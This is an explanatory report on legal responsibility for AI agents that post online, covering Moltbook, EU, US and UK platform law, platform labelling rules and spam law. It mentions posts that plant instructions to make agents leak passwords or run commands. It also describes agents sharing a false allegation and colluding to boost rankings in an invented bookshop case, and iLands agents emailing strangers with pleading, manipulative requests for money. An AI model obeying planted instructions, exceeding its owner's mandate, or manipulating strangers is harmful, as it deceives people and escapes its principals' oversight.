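# Who is responsible when AI agents post, share and amplify content online

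## AI agents as account holders, and the four parties behind them

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over many steps, acting through tools such as a web browser, an email account or a social media account. Unlike a chatbot, which answers the person typing to it, an agent with a social media account writes to strangers, often without anyone reading the message before it goes out. By 2026, people were running agents on the large social networks and on forums built for agents, where the agents post, reply, repost, vote and follow.

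The rules for online speech mostly assume a person behind each account and a platform that hosts what the person says. That assumption fits badly when the account is an agent account, where an AI agent chooses most of the posts or reactions and no person approves each one. Several companies and people contribute to every post, but possibly none of them has read it. Who, then, has to prevent a harmful post, label it as AI-generated, trace it to someone and answer for it?

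Agent accounts are a kind of bot, a term for any automated account, including one that runs a simple script to post the weather every morning. Whoever writes such a script knows in advance what it will post, but an agent's owner knows only its goal and instructions beforehand and learns what it posted afterwards, if at all.

Automated AI accounts were already common on mainstream networks before anyone built a forum for them. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined the top 30 search results for 13 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI-made imagery, and over 80 percent of it came from accounts that specialise in producing and posting it automatically. Instagram's results included only 13 such posts, too few to draw much from. Not all of these specialised accounts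 count as agent accounts, because a person may still pick each video.

### How an agent comes to post

The best-documented way for an AI agent to hold an account uses OpenClaw and Moltbook. OpenClaw, an open-source program by Peter Steinberger, turns a language model into an agent on the owner's own computer. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. For *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and published the instruction files, so readers can inspect the chain of parties behind the agents.

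The model produces text but cannot post anything by itself. Nine of the thirteen agents used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash; the other four used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

The agent software wraps the model in a folder of text files. One holds a personality, another the operating rules, a third the memory that carries over between sessions, and a fourth a routine for visiting the platform. A scheduler woke each agent every 20 minutes, which came to about 400 sessions per agent over the week. In each session the agent worked through seven steps:

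1. Check notifications and reply to comments on its own posts.
2. Fetch the 25 newest posts and pick three of interest.
3. Comment on them.
4. Upvote every post and comment it finds interesting.
5. Follow any agent whose content it has upvoted several times.
6. Write a post, if it has something to say.
7. Save the time of the visit to memory.

No step in the routine requires a person's approval. OpenClaw's default personality file, which nine of the agents used unchanged, includes an instruction to ask before acting externally when in doubt, but the routine has no step for asking.

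The experiment also gives some idea of whose choices shape the posts. Changing only the personality file moved the average length of a post or comment from 9 words to 261, while changing only the model moved it from 96 to 216. The person who writes the personality file, a page of plain English, therefore influences the agent's style at least as much as the company that trained the model. Wilson and colleagues measured only length, tone and choice of forum, so the same may not hold for whether a post is true or harmful.

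The software needs credentials to reach the platform. On Moltbook, it uses an API key, a secret string that it sends with every request. The key identifies the account but not who or what sent the request. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found the platform's database open to anyone in its first days, with 1.5 million of these keys inside. Anybody with a key could post and send messages as the agent it belonged to. Until Moltbook closed a second security hole, anybody could also rewrite existing posts.

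The owner has no control over what happens after that. The host platform, meaning the network, forum or messaging service on which the agent acts, ranks posts and so determines which ones other accounts see. It can also shape what the agent reads next, and therefore what it writes. This affects agents that read a popularity-ranked feed, but Wilson and colleagues' agents largely avoided it because they fetched the newest posts. In *When Agents Talk*, a security study of 228,684 Moltbook posts, 10a Labs (2026) calls the whole arrangement "delegated agency". People write the instructions, software carries them out around the clock, and the platform's feeds influence the results in ways that no single person controls.

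### Moltbook

Entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026, after directing an AI assistant to write its code. The site looks like Reddit. Agents post in topic boards called submolts, comment and vote, mostly through the programming interface. Humans are only supposed to watch. Posts about machine consciousness and a crustacean-themed religion made the site famous within days.

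Within a week of its launch, Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners in the database, or 88 agents per owner. Even that average is unreliable. Gal Nagli of Wiz told the Associated Press that he had directed his own agent to register a million accounts (Huamani, 2026, *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world*). If the total includes those accounts, most of the agents belong to one security researcher.

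Counts of active accounts are far lower. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found 6,159 agents with at least one post or comment in the first three and a half days. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found 15,083 in the first twelve days. Among the accounts whose activity could be timed, half had less than two and a half minutes between their first and last actions. Both agent counts are minimums because the interface does not return everything. The largest count, about 185,000 active agents, comes from *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which also found over 4 million posts and 19 million comments. By April the site listed over 200,000 "human-verified" agents, meaning that a person had claimed them through an account on X.

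It is harder to tell how many of these accounts ran without a person steering them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from timing alone. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, so they should post at regular intervals, while people prompt agents at irregular times. For each of the 9,838 accounts with five or more posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, so a score of 0 means perfectly even posting. Li classed the 15.3 percent of accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 percent that scored above 1.0 as human-influenced. The rest fell in between.

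The 15.3 percent is probably too low, because an agent that wakes on a schedule may not post every time. The routine in Wilson and colleagues' experiment has the agent post only if it has something to say. If an agent wakes at fixed intervals and posts at random on a fraction p of its wakings, its score is the square root of 1 − p. That score falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three wakings in four. An agent that posts on one waking in ten scores 0.95 with no human involved.

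The 54.8 percent is harder to explain away, because a score above 1 requires bursts of posts and long silences. People post that way, but an outage can also produce a high score. An agent that posted every four hours for two weeks, except for one 44-hour gap, would score just over 1 unless the calculation left the gap out.

Li used a 44-hour Moltbook outage as a check. The platform reset every key, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, and 87.7 percent of the accounts that posted in the first six hours afterwards were irregular posters. This is decent evidence that irregular accounts have attentive owners, but it does not establish that the owners dictated the posts.

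There are also signs that much of Moltbook really is machine-written. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* points to the volume of posts and to the blogger Scott Alexander, who connected his own agent to the site and got posts much like the rest. But it can be impossible to tell for any single post, according to Platformer. Moltbook later added a test that agents must pass to publish, a word problem in scrambled text with a five-minute limit. It is a weak filter because, as 10a Labs points out, a person can solve the puzzle by hand or give it to a language model.

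Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, nevertheless agreed to buy Moltbook on 10 March 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026). Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division, and DW reported that the terms were not public. An internal Meta message described Moltbook's appeal as a registry in which each agent is verified and tied to a human owner, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* (2026). Wiz's findings five weeks earlier suggest that Moltbook did not yet work that way.

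### Writing, sharing and amplifying

The seven-step routine mixes acts that the law tends to treat separately. Writing publishes new words under the account's name, as a post or a reply. Sharing passes on something another account wrote. Amplifying, through likes, votes and follows, makes someone else's content more visible without adding any words. A repost both shares and amplifies, because it shows the content to the sharer's followers and raises a count that ranking systems commonly use.

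On Moltbook, writing and sharing are hard to tell apart. Holtz found that 34.1 percent of messages in the first days were exact duplicates of other messages, and that seven templates made up 16.1 percent of everything posted. An agent that posts another agent's text under its own name has published it, though it seems odd to call the posting agent's owner the author.

Amplification is the easiest act to overlook and may have the largest effect on what people see. Price and colleagues measured inequality on Moltbook with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where every account has an equal share, to 1, where one account has everything. The coefficient was 0.601 for posting and 0.992 for upvotes received, so a tiny fraction of accounts collected nearly all the upvotes. Moltbook's public interface returns vote totals without the voters' names, so outside researchers can link posts to accounts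 but cannot tell which accounts upvoted them.

The distinction between generating and spreading content matters in European Union law. Stanusch and colleagues explain that the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act fall on those who provide or deploy systems that generate content, not on platforms that only pass it on. Spreading falls under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks that arise from distribution. An agent that only clicks "like" generates nothing, so it fits poorly under Article 50, but its effect on ranking clearly falls under the Digital Services Act.

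### Developer, deployer, user and host platform

Four parties stand behind an agent's post, and each controls a different part of the chain.

The **developer** makes the technology. This role is often split between a model developer, such as Google or Anthropic, and an agent developer, who builds the software that gives the model memory, a schedule and tools. EU law calls the maker of a finished system its "provider". The **deployer** runs an agent under its own authority and decides what the agent is for. The **user** is the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The **host platform** holds the account, stores the posts and ranks them.

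One person or company often fills two of these roles. Somebody who installs OpenClaw on a laptop and sends the agent to Moltbook is both user and deployer in the ordinary sense, although EU law exempts purely personal use from the deployer's duties. Meta develops its own AI models and, since buying Moltbook, also owns the forum where other companies' models post. Schlicht ran the host platform and deployed his own agent, which had helped build the platform.

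Sometimes a post is caused by someone outside the four parties, such as a thief with a stolen key or a stranger who plants instructions where agents will read them. 10a Labs classed 3,378 of the posts in its sample, about 1.5 percent, as explicitly malicious, including attempts to collect passwords and to get agents to run commands on their owners' computers. An agent that follows such a post is acting for the post's author, while the account, the key and the monthly bill still belong to the agent's owner.

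### Risk duties and liability

These parties can have two kinds of legal obligation. A risk duty applies before anything goes wrong and requires them to assess what could happen, take reasonable steps against it, and keep records. A company can breach this duty even if nobody is harmed, and a regulator usually enforces it. Liability arises after someone has lost money or reputation, and a court has to decide who caused the loss and, for most kinds of claim, whether that person was at fault.

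The same post can give rise to both kinds of responsibility, for different parties. Many countries have safe harbour rules that protect host platforms from liability for other people's content, often only if they meet certain conditions. A platform protected by such a rule may owe a victim nothing for a particular post and still have failed in a general duty to look for that kind of danger.

Liability rules are harder to apply to AI agents than duties to assess risk are. Fault usually depends on what a person knew, intended or should have noticed about a particular statement, but an agent may post a statement that nobody has read. A duty to assess risk concerns the system, so it does not depend on anyone having read the post.

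### The bookshop

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A bookshop owner wants her shop to be more active on a large social network but doesn't have time to post. She subscribes to a service that runs agents for many small businesses on its own servers, using a laboratory's model. She enters a description of the shop, its opening hours and the tone she wants, and connects the shop's account. From then on, the agent posts by itself.

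The laboratory is the model developer, the service is the agent developer, the social network is the host platform, and the owner is the user. It is less clear whether the owner or the service is the deployer, because she chose the purpose but the service runs the software, sets its schedule and holds the credentials.

In **week one** the agent writes posts about new arrivals and answers customers' questions. Nothing on the account mentions an AI.

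In **week two** the agent shares a post falsely alleging that a rival shop sells pirated copies. The owner never asked for posts about competitors and does not see this one until the rival complains.

In week three, 20 accounts run by the same service, including the bookshop's, begin to like and repost one another. Their posts climb in the network's ranking. Nobody at the bookshop, the laboratory or the network told them to do this, and the owner notices only that the shop has gained followers.

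## What the host platform owes when an agent runs the account

In the bookshop example, nobody at the social network reads the agent's posts before they appear. But the network stores them, ranks them and shows them to strangers, and it can take down any post on any account, whoever runs it. Most platform law separates the platform's own content from content that other people supply. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom treat posts by a customer's agent as other people's content, so most of the platform's duties stay the same. The law is harder to apply when a rule depends on what somebody knew or intended, or when the platform runs the agent itself.

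### The European safe harbour

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) protects "hosting" services, which store information that a "recipient of the service" provides. A recipient is any natural or legal person who uses the service. An AI agent is neither, so the recipient must be whoever is behind the account, either the bookshop owner or possibly the company whose service she subscribes to. Which one it is makes no difference to the network, because the definition only requires that the information came from a recipient and not from the platform, whether or not a person wrote or read it.

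Under Article 6, a host is not liable for content it stores as long as it has no actual knowledge that the content is illegal. For damages claims, it must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has that knowledge or awareness, it stays exempt only if it quickly removes the content or blocks access. A host that fails these conditions loses the exemption, but national law decides whether it is liable.

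The knowledge has to be specific. A host does not acquire it by knowing in general that people store illegal posts on its service, or by running a system that recommends posts. So a network that knows an agent runs the bookshop's account still has no knowledge, in the legal sense, of a false statement in one of its posts. Article 8 also rules out any general duty to monitor. Platforms may voluntarily look for illegal content without losing their protection for that reason alone, but they then have knowledge of whatever they find.

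Notices are the other main way a host learns of illegal content. Under Article 16, every host must let anybody report a specific item as illegal. A full notice explains why the item is illegal, gives its exact location and the reporter's name and email address, and includes a statement of good faith. The notice gives the host actual knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". The host must decide on the notice promptly and objectively, and tell the reporter the result. If it removes or demotes a post, or suspends an account, it must give the account holder a statement of reasons. On larger platforms, the account holder then has at least six months to complain, and qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint.

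All of this applies to an agent account as it does to any other, but notices and statements of reasons work less well. A notice covers one item at one address, and an agent can reword the claim and post it from another account faster than the victim can fill in another form. The platform sends the statement of reasons to the electronic contact details it has on file, and if the agent handles that inbox, the statement may never reach a person.

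Hosts that are micro or small enterprises are exempt from the complaint system but not from notice and action. In its first weeks, Moltbook, which had two founders, would probably have owed its European users a reporting form and reasons for removals, if it had enough of those users to come under the act.

### Risk duties of very large platforms

Platforms with more than 45 million users in the Union have further duties that apply even if no one sends a notice. Article 34, in the text that the European Union's Agency for Fundamental Rights publishes, requires them to identify and assess "systemic risks" that come from the design, functioning or use of their services. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections and public health.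 Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against these risks, such as redesigning a feature or adjusting the ranking system.

Agent accounts fit the wording of Article 34(2) fairly well. The article, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires platforms to analyse how "intentional manipulation" affects the risks, including manipulation "by inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service". Platforms must also consider the amplification and rapid spread of illegal content and of material that breaks their own terms.

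The word "intentional" is difficult to apply to week three of the bookshop example, because 20 accounts boost one another although nobody told them to, and it is hard to name anyone who intended to manipulate the network. This probably matters little, because the general duty in Article 34(1) covers risks from any use of the service, intended or not.

This duty changes more in practice than any other European duty when agents hold accounts. A platform can hardly assess automated exploitation without estimating how many accounts agents run and how much of the voting and sharing comes from them. Opening an interface for AI accounts may also require an assessment before launch.

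The main weakness is that the word "systemic" is vague. Villanueva (2026), in *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'*, a Lawfare legal analysis, reports that researchers and civil society groups find it hard to apply because they cannot tell where the threshold lies, whether one incident is enough to reach it, or how to measure the risk. Platforms must keep the documents behind their assessments for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. These documents help a regulator find out whether a platform considered agents at all, but they don't help a shopkeeper who wants one post removed.

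Australia's government has proposed a duty of care that would oblige platforms to ensure the safety of service features such as AI systems, recommendation algorithms and "bot accounts", according to *Digital duty of care* by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

The European risk duties mostly don't cover private messages. They apply to online platforms, which make information available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Recital 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act excludes email and private messaging from that category because the sender chooses a finite set of recipients, but public groups and open channels can qualify. An agent that sends 10,000 direct messages one by one may therefore stay outside the platform rules, while the same text in a single open channel falls under them. A messaging service can still have the more basic duties of a conduit or a host, depending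 on how it works technically.

Recital 14 also treats a group that requires admission as public only if newcomers get in "without a human decision or selection of whom to grant access". The drafters presumably had automatic sign-up in mind. But if an AI agent screens the requests, no human decides, so on a literal reading even a carefully guarded group counts as public.

### Section 230 in the United States

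American law gives platforms much stronger protection. Section 230, a 1996 federal statute, prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is any person or entity responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing the information. The protection for each post therefore depends on whether the platform helped make it.

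When the agent belongs to a customer, the platform's liability is usually easy to decide. Villanueva concludes that X has its strongest case for immunity when a user makes an image with ChatGPT or Midjourney and posts it on X, because the content comes from outside. The same reasoning covers a post that a customer's agent writes. Lawyers could dispute whether the "other" provider is the bookshop owner, the agent service or the model developer, but the platform does not need to know which it is, as long as it is not the platform itself.

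An American platform also generally keeps its immunity even after the victim complains, whereas a European host that ignores a well-founded notice risks losing its protection.

Two decisions of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, show how much a platform can do before it becomes a co-author of its users' content. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software Group*, the platform kept its immunity although it recommended content and sent notifications, because these were neutral tools for communication among users. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, a flat-sharing site lost immunity for part of its service because it required users to answer discriminatory questions, and so contributed materially to the profiles' alleged illegality. It kept immunity for an open "Additional Comments" box that did not tell users what to write.

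These cases leave room for doubt when the platform's own laboratory supplies the model. If the bookshop's service used a Meta model and posted on Facebook, Meta would have helped produce the words. It would presumably argue that a model which follows the customer's instructions is a neutral tool, like the comments box. That argument is good for a post about opening hours that the owner supplied, but weaker for a false allegation that appears nowhere in her instructions, because the model would have added the harmful part.

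### The United Kingdom counts the bot as a user

The United Kingdom's *Online Safety Act 2023* deals with bots expressly. The act regulates "user-generated content", meaning content that a user generates, uploads or shares and that other users may encounter. Section 55(4) brings automated posts into this category by two routes:

- Content counts as the user's own if it comes from "software or an automated tool applied by the user".
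- "A bot or other automated tool is to be regarded as a user" if its functions "include interacting with user-generated content" and it is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider of the service".

The "provider of the service" here is the host platform. The bookshop's agent meets both conditions of the second route, because it replies to customers and the platform does not control it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, the first route depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. On that reading, the agent fits the first route too, because the bookshop's owner applies it, even though it runs on another company's servers.

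Under European law, the user must be a natural or legal person behind the account, whereas in Britain the bot itself can be the user. In Britain, an agent is therefore a user even if nobody can find its owner, and the platform's duties about user content cover its posts.

The hard part for the platform is deciding whether a post is illegal. Under section 192 of the act, it must have reasonable grounds to infer that all elements of an offence are present, including the mental ones, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. For bots, the platform applies this test to "a person who may be assumed to control the bot", or to the actual controller if it knows who that is.

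This works well for a simple script, since whoever wrote the script chose its messages and presumably meant them, but an agent's controller may never have seen the post. Suppose an offence requires the sender to know that a statement is false. The platform may find the mental element present if it assumes the controller approved the post, but probably won't if it assumes the controller merely switched the agent on. The wording does not specify which to assume. Oddly, honest labelling could make a post harder to class as illegal, because the label "run by an AI agent" gives the platform a reason to doubt that anybody meant what was posted, which it could infer from an ordinary account.

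British law covers more private communication than the European risk duties do. Section 55(2) exempts emails, SMS and MMS messages and live one-to-one calls. It does not exempt direct messages inside a social network, so those an agent sends to customers count as regulated content.

### When the platform runs the agent

All three systems become less favourable to the platform when the agent belongs to the platform. The best-known example is Grok, the AI chatbot on X. Users tag it under a post, often to ask whether a video is real, and it replies in public. Villanueva points out that the same company runs the network, the model and the interface that displays the answer.

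In Europe, the safe harbour covers information provided by a recipient of the service. Under Recital 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, it does not cover information that the platform itself provides, or platforms whose active role gives them knowledge of the information or control over it. Under Article 6(2), it also does not apply when the recipient acts under the platform's authority or control. Grok's answer comes from X's side, so X would have to explain in what sense a user provided it.

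The best available argument for treating an agent's post as user content is that a user asked for it. In *Embedded GenAI on Social Media*, Leerssen (2024) examined a similar argument about Imagine, a Meta feature that lets people create images inside Instagram and Facebook. The platform generates the images, but a user decides whether to post each one. Leerssen concluded that the safe harbour could still apply in many such cases, but that live streaming would be a harder case because the user may have no chance to check the output before it goes public.

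Grok's public replies are more like the live stream than Imagine, because the user writes a question and the answer appears on the network without the user's approval. Leerssen's reason for keeping the safe harbour therefore doesn't apply, and X probably cannot rely on the safe harbour for the answer, though it still can for the user's question and for the video.

American law reaches a similar point through the phrase "in whole or in part". X can argue that Grok is a neutral tool when it restates a question or brings up other people's reporting. Villanueva finds this argument weaker once the model writes the verdict that users are supposed to rely on. A closer precedent is *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let claims proceed against a company whose own processing of public records had allegedly introduced errors. By analogy,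 a false answer from Grok is separate information from the video it describes, and X is responsible for creating it. As of April 2026, no court had set a clear rule for this situation.

Losing the immunity would not mean losing the case. It would only allow a court to hear the claim.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can also avoid the Section 230 question by using Section 5 of the FTC Act. That section prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, so the agency can examine whether a service's design leads users to trust an unreliable tool. Villanueva thinks this approach suits the Grok problem better than arguments about publishers do. The agency's record is mixed. In 2025 it challenged a company's accuracy claims for an AI detection tool, but it has also set aside a 2024 order about an AI product, saying the order burdened AI innovation.

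Under the British act, the platform's duties depend largely on who prompted the agent. When a user tags Grok, the user has arguably "applied" an automated tool, so the answer is user-generated content and falls under the platform's ordinary duties. If Grok posted without a prompt, it would not count as a user, because X controls it, and the post would be "provider content". Section 55 also exempts comments on provider content from regulation, so on a literal reading the rules on user content would cover neither an unprompted post by the platform's own agent nor the comments under it.

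X would struggle to deny that it controls Grok. Part 12 of the act, *Interpretation and final provisions*, treats anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on a service as controlling the tool's output, but only when determining who provides the service.

In a case between those of Grok and the bookshop's agent, the platform supplies the agent and a customer runs it. X did this in 2026 with Grok bot accounts, according to *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026). Recital 23 of the European act offers some guidance on control. In its example, traders may be acting under an online marketplace's control if the marketplace sets their prices. A network that lets a business write its agent's instructions looks more like an ordinary host, while one that also decides what the agent posts about, and when, is closer to the marketplace.

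The Digital Services Act's risk duties also apply to a platform's own agents, and for the largest platforms they mostly replace the AI Act's. Leerssen points to a recital of the AI Act under which an AI model embedded in such a platform is presumed to meet the AI Act's risk management duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover.

### Platforms' own rules in 2026

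Platforms also set their own rules, and several changed them in the second half of 2026. Most of the new rules concern what an account looks like rather than whether an agent operates it.

Instagram announced on 31 August that it would reduce the reach of unlabelled profiles that feature an AI-generated person. TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* reports that it also renamed its "AI creator" label "AI-generated profile", after users complained about profiles that seemed to show real people but did not. According to the trade publication Net Influencer, Instagram notifies accounts it catches without the label and may make them ineligible for recommendation in places such as Reels and Explore. Accounts that voluntarily add the label lose no reach.

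Instagram's rule on unlabeled AI-generated profiles does not apply to people who use AI for captions, graphics or photo edits, as iGeeksBlog's *Instagram will limit reach for unlabeled AI-generated profiles* explains. It also does not cover other kinds of mass-produced AI content, according to *Instagram Will Demote AI-Generated Influencers If They Don't Clearly Label Their Account* (Bell, 2026). The rule therefore does not require a label on the bookshop's account, even if an agent writes every word under a photograph of the shop.

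On 2 December Meta extended the penalty from profiles to posts on Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label realistic AI-generated images, video and audio, whereas Meta's help pages had previously required labels for realistic video and audio but not images. If Meta detects an unlabelled post, the post is ineligible for recommendation until the creator adds a label or wins a review. *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that accounts that repeatedly fail to label face restrictions on the whole profile or page, and that Facebook's page-level label becomes "AI-generated Page". The rules exempt cartoons, other obviously stylised material and minor edits, and they do not cover text, which is most of what an agent writes.

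X has focused on checking whether a human is present. Since October, it can require a selfie video or a Face ID or Touch ID check when its systems suspect that a bot runs an account, and Hutchinson reports that waving a hand in front of the camera will soon be another option. These checks only establish that a person is present on the day, so the bookshop owner would pass and her agent would carry on posting. Moltbook's puzzle for agents has the opposite flaw, since a person can solve it. Facebook's version is voluntary, and 9to5Mac's *Facebook announces face scanning to confirm you're a human* describes a badge for users who submit a face scan.

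In November, X showed advertisers a test of automated labels that indicate whether AI helped make a post and give the reasons for that classification. According to *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026), the explanations are meant to help creators contest mistakes, and X can use their objections to improve its detector. These labels come closer to covering an agent's posts than Meta's rules do, but there is a serious risk that they will mark a person's own work as machine-made.

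Article 14 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain such restrictions in their terms and to enforce them diligently, objectively and proportionately. Platforms must also give account holders a statement of reasons when they demote a post, because demotion restricts its visibility. Instagram tells creators about such penalties through a tool called Account Status. A study of pole dancing creators called the tool "merely performative", according to LSE's *Instagram's Account Status tools criticised as opaque, ineffective and discriminatory by creators*. The creators' complaints were about hidden demotion in general, not AI labels, but Instagram uses the same tool to tell people about the new penalties.

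### Do platforms enforce their bot rules?

A 2024 test suggests that platforms enforced their bot policies badly. Radivojevic and colleagues at the University of Notre Dame read the policies of X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn for *Social Media Bot Policies*. They then used browser automation software to run a bot with AI-generated content on each platform. All eight let the bot operate. The posts were harmless, so the test measured whether platforms keep bots out, not whether they catch harmful ones. It also predates the 2026 rules and the spread of agents.

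In 2026, Meta acted against a group of inauthentic accounts only after an outside body asked about them. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's content decisions, was examining a misleading post when it noticed obvious signs of deception around the page that had published it. After the Board asked about the accounts linked to the page, Meta disabled three of them for engagement abuse and inauthenticity, which also removed the page and the post. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Meta's Stars programme. One case cannot establish how often Meta misses such accounts, but the company had the account data all along.

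To enforce the December rules, Instagram relies on creators' own disclosures and on technical signals in media files, and it concedes that automated systems cannot identify every AI-generated post (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts whether Meta will enforce the rules effectively, given how many AI-made fake veterans and faith healers are already on its platforms. Text is even harder to police, because a pasted paragraph has no file to carry such a signal.

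X's problem with bots is older. Elon Musk promised to rid the network of them when he bought it, but Hutchinson mentions reports that the problem has grown worse since.

Weak enforcement has legal consequences mainly in Europe. A very large platform that has rules banning or labelling automated accounts but doesn't enforce them would struggle to show how it reduces the risk of automated exploitation. It is less clear whether failing to enforce a rule also breaches the Article 14 duty to apply it diligently, because that article may govern only how a platform restricts people, not whether it must restrict them.

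### Week two at the bookshop

In week two the agent shares a post falsely alleging that a rival shop sells pirated copies. Before the rival complains, the network is not liable in the European Union because it does not know about the post. Its ranking system recommended the post, but that does not count as knowledge.

The rival then sends a notice with the address of the post, an explanation and a statement of good faith. Nobody can tell from a post whether a shop's stock is genuine, so the rival's denial alone probably does not let a diligent host recognise the illegality without detailed examination. Invoices from the publishers would make the case much stronger, and a court ruling would practically settle it. Once the evidence makes the illegality clear without such an examination, the network must act quickly or lose its protection.

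The agent's share and the original post have separate addresses, so the rival should report both. Removing the original usually leaves an ordinary repost empty, but it doesn't remove the text if an agent has copied it into a new post, as agents on Moltbook often did. If the network removes the bookshop's post, it sends the reasons to the account's contact address. The owner may learn from that message what her agent did, provided it goes to her and not to the agent service.

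In the United States, the network can do nothing and keep its immunity, with or without the invoices, because the agent belongs to a customer, the allegation came from another account, and the network only hosted and ranked it. The rival can ask for removal under the network's terms, but any lawsuit would have to be against someone else.

British law leads to much the same result for different reasons. The agent is a user and its post is regulated content, but content is illegal under the act only if it amounts to a criminal offence, and defamation in England is a civil matter. Even if some offence covered false allegations about a business, the network would have to attribute a guilty mind to the person assumed to control the bot, and the bookshop owner had never seen the post.

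The outcome would be different if the network's own agent had made the allegation, for instance in answer to a customer who asked whether the rival's books were genuine. The European safe harbour would probably not cover the answer, Section 230 might not either, and the rival would have a defendant it could easily locate.

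## Spam law and the question of who counts as the sender

An AI agent can email strangers without going through a social network, and most of the European platform rules don't cover email. Lawmakers dealt with automated commercial messages long before AI agents existed, and they divided responsibility among the business that benefits from a message, the party that transmits it and the carrier that passes it along. This division suits agents fairly well because it doesn't depend on anyone having written or read the message.

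### Three roles in the CAN-SPAM Act

The main American law on commercial email is the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which the U.S. Code prints as *Controlling the Assault of Non-Solicited Pornography and Marketing* (2022). It does not ban unsolicited email. A business may write to strangers until they object, whereas European law generally requires an individual's consent first. The act covers any email whose primary purpose is to promote a commercial product or service, even if it goes to only one person. Four definitions determine who is responsible:

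- To **initiate** a message is to originate it, transmit it, or procure its origination or transmission. More than one person can initiate the same message.
- To **procure** a message is intentionally to pay or induce "another person" to initiate it on one's behalf.
- **Routine conveyance** is the automatic transmission, routing or storage of a message for which "another person" has chosen the recipients. It does not count as initiating.
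- The **sender** is an initiator whose own product, service or website the message promotes.

Suppose the bookshop owner pays a marketing firm to find likely customers and email them. The firm initiates the messages because it transmits them. She also initiates them because she paid the firm to send them, and she is the sender because they promote her books. Gmail, which delivers them, only conveys them. If she had uploaded her own list of addresses and the firm's software had automatically sent her advertisement to it, the firm would have a good argument that it only conveyed the messages too.

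Every initiator must use accurate header information and avoid subject lines that it knows, or should know, are misleading. It must also identify the message as an advertisement, explain how to opt out, and give the sender's postal address. The opt-out mechanism must work for at least 30 days after the message is sent. LexisNexis' *Complying with the CAN-SPAM Act*, a guide for lawyers, explains that initiators must meet all the act's requirements except certain opt-out duties, which apply only to senders.

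The main one of those duties is to stop sending messages to people who opt out, which a sender must do within 10 business days of the request. A firm working for the sender also breaks the law if it keeps sending messages when it knows, or the circumstances imply, that the request covers them. The duty therefore stays with the business being promoted, even if it hires a new marketing firm.

A business can be liable for letting others promote it through emails with false headers. A company that only supplies that business with goods or services generally is not liable, unless it owns more than half of the business, or knows about the emails and expects to profit from them. A laboratory that sells access to its model will usually meet neither condition.

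The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and internet providers that the messages harm can enforce the act, but ordinary recipients cannot sue. A state can claim up to $250 per message, and a provider usually up to $25.

### iLands and the emails nobody ordered

In August and September 2026, AI agents from a service called iLands emailed strangers offering to do paid work. Users create agents with names and personalities, and the service provides the infrastructure for them to act on the internet. One agent told Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, that a poem on his website repeated a myth, then tried to sell him research. Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) counts more than a dozen such messages in three days, all from the domain iLands.app, with prices of around $25.

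The agents were looking for work because iLands gives each one a limited balance of tokens, units of account each worth about a tenth of a cent of computing. According to an explanation by the founder, Kaixin Tang, reproduced in Smith (2026), new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens, spend about 230 a day on average, and can earn more by selling things. At that rate the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days, and a $20 sale would pay for almost three more months. An agent with no tokens enters "Deep Rest", which Tang described as recoverable.

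The emails could sound desperate. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that an agent called Yun described looking for work as a "survival mechanic", and its profile picture seemed to show a child. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in a week. Some only asked him questions, but most requested a donation or offered to work for pay, according to *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026).

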